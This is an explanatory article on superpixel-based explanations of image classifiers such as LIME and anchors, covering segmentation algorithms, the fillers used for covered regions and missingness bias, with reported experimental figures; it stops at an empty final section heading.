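# Superpixel-based explanations of image classifiers and the problem of unrealistic counterfactual images

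## Explaining one prediction by keeping part of the image

A superpixel explanation is an account of why an image classifier gave a particular photograph its label. To make one, a program divides the photograph into small regions, keeps some and covers the rest, then runs the classifier on the altered image and compares the output with the original output. After enough trials, it can list the regions that mattered most, or a group of regions that was enough by itself to produce the label. Most of the problems with this method come from covering regions.

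### What the classifier returns

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a probability for every label on a fixed list. The label with the highest probability is the prediction. Because the list is fixed, a photograph of something that isn't on it still gets one of the listed labels.

The standard list of labels has 1,000 entries. It comes from a yearly competition, first held in 2010, that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs from the web, and ImageNet-1k is the part that the competition made famous, with 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 for validation. The choice of labels is lopsided. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, counts 118 breeds of dog among the 1,000 labels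 and only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) write in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that accuracy on this list is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition. They relabelled the validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing on the list. When an image shows several objects, its one official label usually reflects the search query that retrieved it.

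Multimodal language models, which take an image and write text, do not return probabilities over such a list, so researchers have to map their free-text answers onto it. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) did this for 625 of the classes. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 classified 76.4% of the images correctly according to the original labels and 82.4% according to corrected labels. The best classifier in the comparison, EVA-02, scored about 90% on both. Most work on superpixel explanations concerns classifiers that use a fixed list of classes.

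Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave Google's Inception network a picture containing a Labrador and an acoustic guitar. The network returned "electric guitar" with probability 0.32, "acoustic guitar" with 0.24 and "Labrador" with 0.21. The top prediction is wrong, though not by much, and someone deciding whether to rely on this network would want to know what in the picture led it to predict "electric guitar".

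Ribeiro and his co-authors treat the network as a black box. They put images in and read probabilities out, without using the network's weights, gradients or architecture. The same procedure therefore works on any classifier, but it requires many queries. In 2016, explaining a single Inception prediction took around ten minutes.

### LIME: a score for each region

Their method is called LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It is old by the standards of the field but far from retired. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, count it among the most prominent methods that work on any model, while listing known problems with its fidelity and stability. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, built a new variant of it and tested that on Inception V3 and ImageNet-1k. The steps below follow the default settings of the software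 as Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) set them out in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*

1. Segment the image. LIME divides the photograph into superpixels, which are connected groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or texture, and treats each group as one unit. A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, and nobody could make sense of a separate score for each. It has perhaps a hundred superpixels. In the guitar picture one of them might be a stretch of fretboard and another a patch of fur.

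2. Switch regions off at random. LIME tosses a fair coin for every superpixel. On heads the superpixel stays as it was; on tails a filler takes its place. A filler is whatever goes where the original content used to be. The 2016 paper used grey, while the software by default paints each superpixel in its own average colour. LIME makes 1,000 altered images in this way. The rule for drawing them, here the coin toss together with the choice of filler, is the perturbation distribution.

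3. Query the model. The classifier processes each altered image, and LIME records the probability of the label under study, say "electric guitar".

4. Weight the samples. An altered image counts for more the closer it is to the original. If a share s of the superpixels is off, the weight is exp(−(1 − √(1 − s))² / (2 × 0.25²)). That works out at 0.98 for an image with a tenth of its superpixels covered, 0.50 with half of them covered and 0.14 with three quarters covered.

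5. Fit a linear model. LIME looks for the best approximation of the recorded probabilities by a sum b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …, with one term per superpixel, where z is 1 if that superpixel is visible and 0 if it is off. "Best" means the smallest weighted sum of squared errors, plus a small penalty on large coefficients. Each coefficient b is the score of its region, also called its attribution. The software then highlights the regions with the highest positive scores, usually five.

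For "electric guitar", Ribeiro and his co-authors kept ten regions, including the fretboard. They thought the fretboard explained why the network had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and took this as a sign that the network was not behaving unreasonably. Each label needs its own run and gets its own scores. Since the probabilities must add up to one, a region that raises the probability of "Labrador" can lower that of "electric guitar", which gives the region a negative score for the guitar.

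Garreau and Mardaoui derived an exact expression for a region's score. If all the samples have the same weight, the score is the average probability over altered images that show the region, minus the average over altered images that hide it.

The word "local" in the name needs some care, as a little arithmetic on the default settings makes clear. Suppose the guitar picture splits into 72 superpixels, the number in Garreau and Mardaoui's own illustration. With a coin toss for each, about 95% of the altered images will have between 28 and 44 superpixels switched off. An image with fewer than a quarter of them off will almost never turn up in 1,000 draws, so its high weight hardly matters. The scores mainly describe how the classifier responds to pictures with half their content gone. (The 2016 paper describes a different rule, which also draws the number of kept regions at random and so produces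 more images that are nearly intact.)

A linear model may also fit the network poorly. The scores summarise the linear model, not the network, and *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) points out that its coefficients do not count as an explanation where it predicts the network's output poorly. Ribeiro and his co-authors knew this, and suggested measuring the fit on the altered images and showing it to the user. They also gave an example that no choice of regions can handle. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", the evidence is the tint of the whole picture, and covering parts of it will not reveal this.

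### Anchors: a condition instead of scores

Garreau and Mardaoui analyzed a detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. In their example, the shape lies across three superpixels, and removed superpixels are filled with black. LIME gives each of the three a score of about one quarter (with p superpixels, about 1/2^(p−1)). LIME has found the right regions, but the detector returns 0 unless all three are kept. A sum of separate scores can't represent that requirement, so a user who sees "a quarter each" might well suppose that two of the regions would produce half the effect.

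An anchor is a set of superpixels which, when kept, leaves the predicted label unchanged in nearly all altered versions of an image. It explains the prediction as a rule that if these regions are present, the label will almost always stay the same. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced anchors in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) and developed them in *Anchors* (2018). Their first example was a photograph of a zebra. When they kept the anchor and covered the remaining regions with a random other picture, Inception V3 still returned "zebra" about 95% of the time.

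For the guitar photograph, an anchor might consist of the fretboard and part of the body. This example is invented, since the original paper gives only LIME scores for that picture. The anchor would be a claim that the top label remains "electric guitar" even with a street scene pasted over the dog and the room. It would not rank the fretboard against the body. It also would not explain why "Labrador" came third, because an anchor concerns only the top label.

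The motivation for using rules was that a linear explanation does not tell its user where it applies. The paper's example is a classifier that sorts sentences into positive and negative. For one sentence containing "not bad", LIME gave the word "not" a positive score, which is reasonable for that sentence. A user who assumed that "not" was also positive in a sentence containing "not good" would get the wrong answer, and the scores give no indication of this limit. The anchor for the first sentence is the pair "not" and "bad", so the user knows that the explanation applies only to sentences containing both words.

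That argument is convincing for text but much weaker for photographs. The words "not bad" appear in many other sentences, but no other photograph contains the same patch of the same zebra, so an image anchor strictly applies only to images that the program makes by altering the original. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded part of this in 2018, writing that their image perturbations gave some insight but do not allow comparison of explanations across images. Their evidence that anchors help people predict a model's behaviour comes from 26 students who worked with tables of personal data and questions about pictures, but saw no superpixel explanations.

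### Enough, required and counterfactual

An anchor is a sufficient condition, though readers can easily mistake it for a necessary one. A passport is enough to prove one's age in a bar, but it is not necessary, because a driving licence also works. A strict bar also requires the document to be in date, but that is not sufficient, since an in-date library card does not prove age.

The zebra anchor's regions were enough for the network to give the label "zebra" when that filler replaced the rest of the image. The network might still have given the label without them, because some other part of the animal might also have been enough. The 2018 paper says that for text, if one of the anchor's words is missing, the user does not know what the model will do. An anchor does show that the regions outside it were not required, at least in most of the altered images. The researchers observed that the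 zebra anchor needed neither four legs nor a head, and they later made similar remarks about a beagle. To show that a feature is essential, a researcher has to remove it and see the label change.

All these altered pictures are counterfactual images in a broad sense, because they are made to find out what the classifier would have returned had the image been different. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) give the basic question as whether the image would still count as a cat if a certain feature were missing. They distinguish this from asking what happens if something else, such as a picture of a dog, replaces the feature. Grey filler is an attempt to remove the feature, while pasting in another photograph, as the anchor papers do, replaces it.

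Much of the literature uses "counterfactual" more narrowly, with a "counterfactual explanation" usually meaning the smallest change that alters the label, as in "the bank would have approved the loan if the income had been slightly higher". The LIME paper used a similar procedure as a baseline for text, removing the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changed or ten words had been removed. The search for an anchor instead looks for the largest changes that keep the label the same, and the prediction is unchanged in most of the counterfactual images it produces.

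Large changes to a photograph produce an image unlike those the classifier learned from. Such images are called out-of-distribution, and Mucsányi and colleagues warn that models usually work much worse on them. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) collected the top labels for 100,000 LIME samples, made from 200 photographs, and found that the labels were heavily concentrated in a few classes such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze", presumably because of the grey patches. Later work calls this kind of effect missingness bias. Every method of this kind has the same problem, because its altered images are unlike any photograph. Those in the zebra example "look nothing like real images", according to the paper that presents them. The network's outputs for altered images may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles photographs.

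## Dividing the image into superpixels

Before a program can cover part of a photograph, it has to divide the image into regions. Most explanation software uses a general-purpose segmentation algorithm for this. LIME uses quickshift by default. Alibi, an open-source library that implements the anchor method of Ribeiro and colleagues, offers quickshift, SLIC and Felzenszwalb's method. Users can also supply their own function, such as one that cuts the image into rectangles. Alibi's documentation recommends tuning the settings, and its example uses a photograph of a Persian cat with SLIC set to produce 15 regions.

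### Four ways to group pixels

SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) is a version of k-means, the standard procedure for sorting points into k clusters. It describes each pixel by five numbers, three for colour and two for position. The user chooses k, the number of superpixels. For an image of N pixels, the program places k centres on a regular grid with spacing S = √(N/k), so in a 224 × 224 image 49 centres start 32 pixels apart. It slightly shifts any centre that falls on an edge. It then assigns each pixel to the nearest centre in its neighbourhood, with distance defined as D = √(d_c² + (d_s/S)² × m²), where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance across the image and m is a setting called compactness. Next, it moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, and it repeats these two steps until the centres hardly move. Finally, it assigns stray pixels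 to a neighbouring superpixel. A high m makes the superpixels squarish, while a low m lets them follow colour edges.

Quickshift works with the same five numbers but has no k. It estimates a density for each pixel, which is high if many nearby pixels have a similar colour, and then links the pixel to the closest one with a higher density. The links form trees that lead up to local density peaks. The program then cuts every link longer than a chosen maximum, and each remaining tree is a superpixel. The user can influence region size only indirectly, through the maximum link length and the kernel size, which is the width of the neighbourhood used to estimate density. Raising either gives fewer, larger regions.

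Felzenszwalb's method links neighbouring pixels and weights each link by their difference in colour or brightness. Each pixel starts as its own region. The program goes through the links from the smallest difference to the largest, merging two regions if the difference between them is small compared with the differences already inside them. Raising the scale setting makes merging easier and so produces larger regions, and another setting controls the minimum size. Users can't set the number of regions directly, and region sizes vary widely.

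Compact watershed first measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel. It treats the result as a landscape in which smooth areas are valleys and edges are ridges, and floods it from starting points called markers. Boundaries form where the water from two markers meets. The compact version also uses each pixel's distance from its marker, which keeps the regions similar in size. The number of markers sets the number of regions.

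### How the regions limit the explanation

None of these algorithms takes the classifier into account. If the tip of a dark ear and a patch of evening sky fall in the same superpixel, the program always keeps or covers them together. LIME gives the pair a single score, and any anchor that includes the ear also includes the sky. More queries will not separate their effects, because no altered image shows one without the other.

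A finer segmentation has a drawback too, because it can lower LIME's scores even when the classifier is unchanged. If a segmentation cuts the shape in Garreau and Mardaoui's brightness detector into ten pieces instead of three, LIME's score for each piece drops from 0.25 to about 0.002.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, found that segmentation matters more than the formula that turns the classifier's outputs into scores, though research papers on these methods tend to concentrate on the formula. They tested more than 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 ImageNet images with three older networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50). To grade an explanation, they covered the image in steps, once starting with the pixels the explanation ranked least important and once with those it ranked most important, and compared the network's average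 probability for the original label in the two cases. A large gap means that the explanation ranked the pixels well. Replacing a 7 × 7 grid with SLIC regions, also set to 49, widened the gap by 2.2 to 2.9 percentage points under four scoring formulas, including LIME's. With the segmentation fixed, the best and worst of those formulas were at most 1.2 points apart.

In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) compared LIME's regions with areas that people had marked. They trained a ResNet-50 network to tell malaria-infected blood cells from healthy ones, and it classified 96% of test images correctly. They selected 100 infected cells with a single visible sign of the parasite and used the 85 that the network classified correctly. For each cell, they took LIME's top region and computed its Jaccard coefficient with the marked area. This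 coefficient is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Segmentation | Mean Jaccard coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Schallner and colleagues tuned every entry except the first to maximise this coefficient. Most of quickshift's shortfall therefore came from its settings, and after tuning it did slightly better than Felzenszwalb's method. The order of the rest may not hold for other images. The researchers expected compact watershed to do worse on large, uneven features, because it cuts an image into small regions of similar size. They abandoned a planned second test on tobacco plants when their classifier got only 50% of the test images right. The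 coefficient compares each explanation with the area where a person marked the visible parasite, so an accurate explanation would have scored low if the network had relied on something else.

### Scanned documents

Algorithms that group pixels by colour are poorly suited to pages of text, where black ink and white paper alternate everywhere. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested LIME on a ResNet-50 network that sorts scanned documents into 16 types. Their data came from RVL-CDIP, a standard collection of 400,000 greyscale scans. They explained predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which the network often confused. They compared quickshift and SLIC with a plain 4 × 4 grid and with boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the writing.

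Repeated runs of LIME on the same page should rank the regions in roughly the same order. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.43 for quickshift, 0.79 for SLIC, 0.93 for text boxes and 0.98 for the grid. The researchers also covered the page, then uncovered the regions in order of importance and scored how early the network's confidence rose. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is earlier, quickshift scored 0.08, SLIC 0.37, the grid 0.59 and text boxes 0.76. Even with text boxes, LIME's linear model accounted for only 56% of the variation in the network's output, compared with 22% with SLIC.

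However, the grid did worse than either superpixel method when the researchers covered regions from the most important down, because confidence fell more slowly. Part of the text boxes' lead may come from the rest of the page, which was not one of their regions and so presumably stayed visible. When the researchers added the rest of the page as an extra region, the uncovering score dropped from 0.76 to 0.18.

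The most useful finding is that the SLIC version of LIME often failed to reveal a known flaw in the collection. Many of the documents carry identification codes that differ by document type, and networks learn to identify the type from the code. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages and found 15 on which the text-box version of LIME ranked the code as the most important region. The SLIC version ranked the code among its top five regions on only 5 of those 15 pages, and on the other 10 the code's average rank was about 39. The researchers attribute this to SLIC merging the small code with the background around it, which is another form of the ear-and-sky problem. The comparison somewhat favours text boxes, since the 15 pages were chosen because that method had found the code on them. Still, someone auditing this network with SLIC would probably have missed the shortcut on most of those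 pages.

SLIC did better than a grid on photographs, but for documents a grid was better on most measures. The document grid had only 16 regions, which helps explain why its results were so stable. When the researchers combined text boxes with a 30 × 10 grid, the correlation between runs fell below SLIC's.

### More regions need more queries

With d regions, there are 2^d ways to keep some and replace the rest. The 15 regions of the Persian cat example allow 32,768 patterns, 20 regions allow 1,048,576, and 49 allow about 563 trillion. LIME can use a small sample of these patterns because its linear model estimates only one score per region and a constant, but the sample must still be much larger than the number of regions. In tests by Pihlgren and Främling with about 49 regions, LIME's formula reached a gap of only 6.8 points with 50 random samples, about as many samples as unknowns. Using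 400 samples, or around eight per region, gave most of the benefit, with a gap of 24.1 points compared with 25.8 for 4,000 or 8,000 samples, depending on the network.

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, asked whether a cleverer program could use fewer queries. Using communication theory, they treated the correct explanation as a message and each query as one use of a noisy channel. Suppose that k of the d regions matter and the task is to find out which. The information needed, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose k regions from d. Picking out 5 regions from 50 takes 21 bits, and 5 from 500 takes about 38.

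Each query can supply at most C bits of information, where C depends on how noisy the outputs are, so T queries supply at most T × C bits. If the answer requires more than C bits per query, no program can recover it reliably, however it chooses its queries or analyses the results. As the number of queries grows, with the answer still requiring that same number of bits per query, the probability of a wrong answer approaches 1. Below the limit, a search through every possible answer will eventually succeed. In a small simulation by Karakaya and Ercetin with 12 features, 2 of which mattered, such a search needed fewer queries than the kind of regression that LIME uses. For a fixed number of queries, the limit sets a maximum number of regions, above which the explanation can't be recovered reliably.

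One demonstration used a stock photograph of an astronaut, with the face defined as the part that mattered. The photograph was divided with SLIC into more and more regions, and linear regression estimated a score for each region from 300 queries, however many regions there were. The scores correlated closely with the true answer while the number of regions was well below 150. The correlation then dropped quickly, approaching zero as the number of regions reached and passed 300. In a separate illustration with 800 queries, about 60 superpixels were enough to locate the face, but an attempt to score some 10,000 pixels separately failed.

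This experiment supports less than the theorem does. Its "model" was a formula that added up the brightness of the face and some random noise, not an image classifier. A linear regression should also break down when it has as many unknowns as observations, so the collapse near 300 shows only that this procedure fails there, and a better one might not. The increase from 21 to 38 bits for ten times as many regions suggests that finding a few important regions gets harder only slowly as the number of regions grows.

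The theorem is harder to apply to a real network, which normally returns the same output every time it processes the same image. In that case the "noise" is whatever part of the output a sum of region scores cannot express. Karakaya and Ercetin model it as random, which they describe as a worst-case assumption. For an actual classifier, their limit is therefore closer to a reasonable warning than to a proof of impossibility. If someone divides a photograph into 800 regions, runs LIME with its usual 1,000 queries and gets a scattered pattern, the segmentation is more likely to be the cause than the network.

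### Regions in the shape of objects

Segment Anything (2023), a model from Meta, outlines the objects in an image without labels for them. Researchers soon used its outlines in place of superpixels. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduces one such method, *DSEG-LIME*, which uses Segment Anything inside LIME. Segment Anything outlines everything it can find, and DSEG-LIME discards outlines smaller than 500 pixels. It arranges the rest in a tree, so that a door or a windscreen comes under its car. DSEG-LIME uses the top level of the tree as its regions and adds leftover pixels to the nearest one. LIME then proceeds as usual.

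Knab and his co-authors tested this on 100 selected images with the network EfficientNetB4, using 256 queries per image. They adjusted the four classical algorithms to produce similar numbers of regions, about 21 on average. With standard LIME, removing the highlighted regions changed the label in 72 images when the regions came from Segment Anything, compared with 33 to 44 for the classical algorithms. Keeping only the highlighted regions preserved the label in 77 images with Segment Anything, compared with 79 with watershed and 74 with SLIC. Object outlines were therefore much better for finding regions necessary for the label, but no better for finding regions sufficient for it, and an anchor must be sufficient.

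In a study with 87 participants and 20 images, people preferred the object-shaped regions, giving them an average rating of 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the runner-up, Felzenszwalb's method. But the participants were judging which pictures "best explain the concept" that the network had predicted. A neat outline of a banana is a good answer to that question whether or not the network used the whole banana. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that explanations people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works.

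The objection to such regions is that they build a human category into the explanation before the classifier is first queried. If the program offers a whole dog as one region, the explanation can show that the dog mattered, but not that a patch of its fur would have been enough. In one example from *Beyond Pixels*, EfficientNetB4 labelled a cross between a horse and a zebra "zebra", and the top-level explanation highlighted the entire animal. The explanation singled out the zebra-like patterns only after a second round split the animal into parts. In another photograph, of a hermit crab on sand, Segment Anything returned the whole image as one region, which left LIME with no separate regions to compare, while SLIC still produced usable regions.

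Later versions of Segment Anything use human categories more directly. The version in Meta's *SAM 3* (2025) can find every object that matches a noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", and its training data contain 4 million different concept labels. This lets users choose regions by naming them, but they may name the wrong ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) raised a similar concern that someone might misapply Explain Any Concept, an early method based on the first version, to medical images by using unrelated concepts such as cats or trains. Object outlines also cause trouble when an inpainting model fills in removed regions, because the outline alone may lead it to redraw the object.

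Another option is to derive the regions from the classifier itself. In *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) collected the network's internal activations at several layers, enlarged them to a common size and grouped the pixels with k-means, so that pixels the network processes similarly fall in the same region. Their test networks had learned ten classes, none of them human. In a photograph of a woman beside a car, SLIC and Felzenszwalb's method drew regions around parts of the woman, while the activation-based method grouped her with the wheels. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair argue that regions for things the network treats as irrelevant may make the explanation misleading.

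That example is weaker than it looks. An extra region for the person may do no harm, because if the network does not use her pixels, covering them should change little and the region's score should be close to zero. The result also depended on the settings, since she got her own region when the method used ten clusters instead of five. The method also needs access to the network's internals, while LIME and anchors do not.

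In a clearer example from the same paper, Boubekki and colleagues grouped the activations for all the training images of birds. One of the ten groups contained heads, tails, long feathers and eyes, together with a watermark printed on one of the photographs. A person dividing up that photograph would be unlikely to put the watermark in the same category as the bird's head.

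## Covering the rest with a flat colour or another photograph

After dividing a photograph into regions, a program keeps some and would ideally leave out the rest. It can nearly do this with text, by deleting a word and passing on a shorter sentence. But most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, which cannot take an image with a hole in it, so the program has to fill the removed regions with something.

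A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image. At each position, a 3 × 3 filter multiplies each of the nine pixel values under it by a weight and adds up the results. All nine values have to be numbers, so "removing" a pixel means choosing another number for it. Zero adds nothing to the sum, but it is still a colour, either black or, if the software has already subtracted the average colour of the training images, a shade of grey. A filter that responds to edges will also respond strongly where fur meets a block of zeros. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, set a square in the middle of a dog photograph to zero and found a bright line of activity along the square's top edge after the first block of layers in ResNet-50.

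*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) offers a medical comparison. If a patient's blood sugar is unknown and someone enters 0, the model receives a fatal reading rather than no reading. The same problem arises with medical images, where *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) warns that it is unclear which replacement values are neutral. Partly for this reason, it rejects tests that delete pixels as a measure of explanation quality in its setting.

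In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) gave the name "missingness bias" to the error that arises when a classifier reacts to the filler instead of ignoring it.

### What each filler leaves and adds

*REVEX* (2024) lists the colours that different methods use to cover parts of an image. RISE covers random parts with black, occlusion sensitivity moves a grey patch across the image, and LIME fills each covered region with its mean colour.

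| Filler | What stays visible | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black or grey | The region's outline | A colour that may suit some other label, and sharp edges |
| The region's mean colour | Outline and average colour | Flat patches |
| Blur | Colour and coarse shapes | Smooth smudges |
| Random noise | Outline | A speckled texture |
| Another photograph | Part of the outline, as a seam | The objects, textures and edges of the second picture |

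The outline of a covered object can be enough for a classifier to identify it. Balasubramanian and Feizi covered the labelled object in ImageNet photographs, following its exact contour. They then cut the same mask into quarters and swapped them to opposite corners, which kept the amount of black or grey the same but destroyed the shape. Breaking the mask also exposed parts of the object, so accuracy should have risen. For sunglasses and obelisks, it rose much less with black or grey than with a masking method designed to hide the outline. The fill colours probably added to the problem, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. For some classes, such as T-shirts, ResNet-50 could even be more accurate with the whole object covered than with the broken mask. Someone who covered a pair of sunglasses and still got "sunglasses" might conclude that the network relied on the face, when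 it was responding to the shape of the mask.

The sharp boundary around a covered region is a worse problem for superpixels than for squares, because superpixels follow the edges of objects. RISE avoids sharp boundaries by enlarging a coarse grid into a mask with gradual transparency. Gradual transparency is harder to use with an anchor, where each region is either kept or replaced.

Colour can also mislead in the other direction, by changing the label when the visible part of the picture might have been enough to keep it. Balasubramanian and Feizi report that, with black filler, ResNet-50 often labelled the prairie grouse "black grouse", and that it mistook another bird, the bee eater, for a kite or a vulture. Black filler also can't test a region that is already black, since covering it changes nothing. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes the same problem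 in integrated gradients, a method that scores pixels by comparing a photograph with a blank image. If the blank image is black, the black parts of a killer whale score zero.

Filling a region with its own mean colour avoids introducing a foreign colour, but it hides less. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring superpixels: white, black, red, green, blue, pink, a random colour for each region, and each region's mean. It measured how far the probability of the original label moved as more regions were covered. The mean colour moved it less than any single colour did, and the difference grew as the regions got smaller. Painting every small region in its average colour turns a photograph into a mosaic, which people can often still recognise. The mean colour is the default filler in LIME's software, so a low LIME score may mean only that the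 average colour was a good substitute for the region.

Blur has a similar weakness. Its appeal, according to Mucsányi and colleagues, is that it can erase information without necessarily adding any. In their example, taken from Fong and Vedaldi, blurring the flute in a photograph of a flautist sharply reduces the network's confidence in "flute", though a person can still guess what the musician is holding. Jain and colleagues found that they could roughly identify photographs by eye even when the whole image was blurred. If a network can do the same, blurring a region won't change the label even when the label depends on that region. Blur also affects regions unequally, because it barely changes a patch of clear sky but noticeably changes a patch of grass.

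Covering part of an image can also add something that a model responds to. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) reports that some agents responded to a blurred patch as if it were the target they were meant to reach. The researchers replaced the blur with an average of many frames from the agents' environment. These agents were not classifiers, but the mistake does not seem specific to agents.

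Noise removes colour and texture more thoroughly. However, independent random pixels hardly ever occur in training images, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. *IBO* (2024) describes a compromise called noisy linear imputation, which estimates each missing pixel from the visible pixels around it and adds a little noise. Inpainting generates new content for the region.

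### Missing squares and the label "crossword puzzle"

Jain and colleagues made the most detailed study of how fillers affect a classifier. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer of similar size, ViT-S, on ImageNet and tested both on 10,000 validation images. They divided each 224 × 224 image into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels, then removed more and more squares, either at random or in order of salience, a rough measure of how much each square affects the output. For ResNet-50, they painted the removed squares black.

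With half the squares blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated on a few labels unrelated to the photographs, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". One photograph of a flatworm was classified as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing. "Crossword puzzle" is a reasonable label for a picture full of black squares, but it doesn't help identify which part of the flatworm mattered.

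Many predictions changed even when the researchers removed the least salient squares first, so the loss of important content can't be the main explanation. To see how close the new labels were to the old ones, they measured the distance between them in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. A change from "beagle" to "foxhound" would count as small. Once 49 squares, a quarter of the image, were black, ResNet-50's new labels were largely unrelated to the picture.

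Using the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave very similar results to black. Blur still caused bias, but less. The effect also appeared in ResNet-18, Inception V3 and VGG-16. It was weaker with very large squares. In a separate test on 21,634 photographs containing people, the researchers covered the people and checked the labels for everything else in the scene. ResNet-50 was more likely than the transformer to change those labels.

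Jain and colleagues then ran LIME with eight filler colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to either zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the squares that LIME ranked highest. The rankings for ResNet-50 agreed only slightly more than random ones, so using black instead of yellow, for example, would have given an almost unrelated explanation of the same prediction.

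That result probably overstates the disagreement in ordinary use. The eight colours include bright green and magenta but not grey, and few people would choose magenta. LIME also used only 1,000 altered images for 196 squares, about five per square. Pihlgren and Främling's tests suggest that this is low, so some of the disagreement may come from random sampling. Comparing two runs with the same colour would have shown how much.

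Square patches also exaggerate the problem. Balasubramanian and Feizi measured ResNet-50's accuracy as they covered more and more of each image in random order, using roughly the same number of regions for each kind of segmentation. The table gives the accuracy averaged over all amounts of covering. Layer masking, their own method, limits the filler's influence.

| Regions | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
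|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 squares | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| SLIC superpixels | 35% | 42% | 54% |
| Quickshift superpixels | 40% | 46% | 55% |

Grey filler did 34 percentage points worse than layer masking with squares, 12 points worse with SLIC and 9 points worse with quickshift. Scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword, more so than irregular patches do. Covering squares at random did even more damage than covering the most salient ones first, because salient squares tend to be adjacent and form one solid shape. Superpixels do not remove the bias, though. Jain and colleagues found that blacking out 50 SLIC regions in images with more than 130 still had a significant effect on ResNet-50.

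The effect of a grey filler also depends on how the network was trained. Jain and colleagues trained their networks on photographs with only random cropping and flipping. Many newer training recipes also cover parts of the images with grey, and Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained this way lost far less accuracy when they covered parts of the test images. Grey is a sensible filler for such a network, so anyone explaining a classifier should check whether its training included grey patches. However, this network still showed signs of using the shape of the mask when classifying sunglasses and megaliths.

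### Dropping tokens, retraining and layer masking

Vision transformers can process an image with parts left out. A transformer such as ViT-S cuts the image into 16 × 16-pixel patches and converts each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers can process any number of tokens, so the program can remove a patch by deleting its token before these layers run. Nothing replaces the deleted token, and the remaining tokens keep their original positions.

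With this method, the transformer's predictions stayed spread across the classes, and when a label changed, the new one was usually related to the old one. LIME's explanations no longer depended on the filler colour, because the method used none. Removing the squares that LIME ranked highest changed the transformer's label sooner than removing random squares. For ResNet-50, covering the highest-ranked squares had been about as effective as covering random ones, because covering almost any part of the image changed the label.

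Token dropping requires a transformer and access to its code, so it does not work on a black box. The patches also do not line up with superpixels, and Jain and colleagues dropped a token if any pixel in its patch belonged to a removed region, which removes slightly more than the region. Some of the benefit comes from the type of network, because ViT-S did much better than ResNet-50 even when the researchers painted its patches black. But a good explanation of a transformer does not help someone who needs to explain a ResNet already in use.

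The other remedy is to retrain the network on images with missing parts. Jain and colleagues removed a random half of the squares from each image during training. Afterwards ResNet-50 changed its predictions much less readily, and its own LIME explanations identified important squares better than random rankings or explanations made for other networks did. Retraining requires the training data and enough computing power, and their ResNet-50 took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. A more serious problem is that retraining produces a different network, so an explanation of the new one may not hold for the original. Developers can avoid this problem by training with missing patches from the start and using that network.

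Layer masking is meant to let convolutional networks ignore hidden areas, as token dropping does for transformers, without retraining. At every layer, the program blanks out the hidden area and fills a narrow strip along its border with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so that the filters don't encounter an abrupt edge. It then applies the layer and works out which positions in the output depend on visible content. Near the end, where the network averages over all positions, the program rescales the result to account for the hidden ones. With half the squares removed at random, ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of the images correctly. Layer masking is a partial exception to the rule that convolutional networks need a replacement for every pixel, because it still uses filler, but only in the narrow strip. Like token dropping, it needs access to the network's layers.

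### Correcting the scores afterwards

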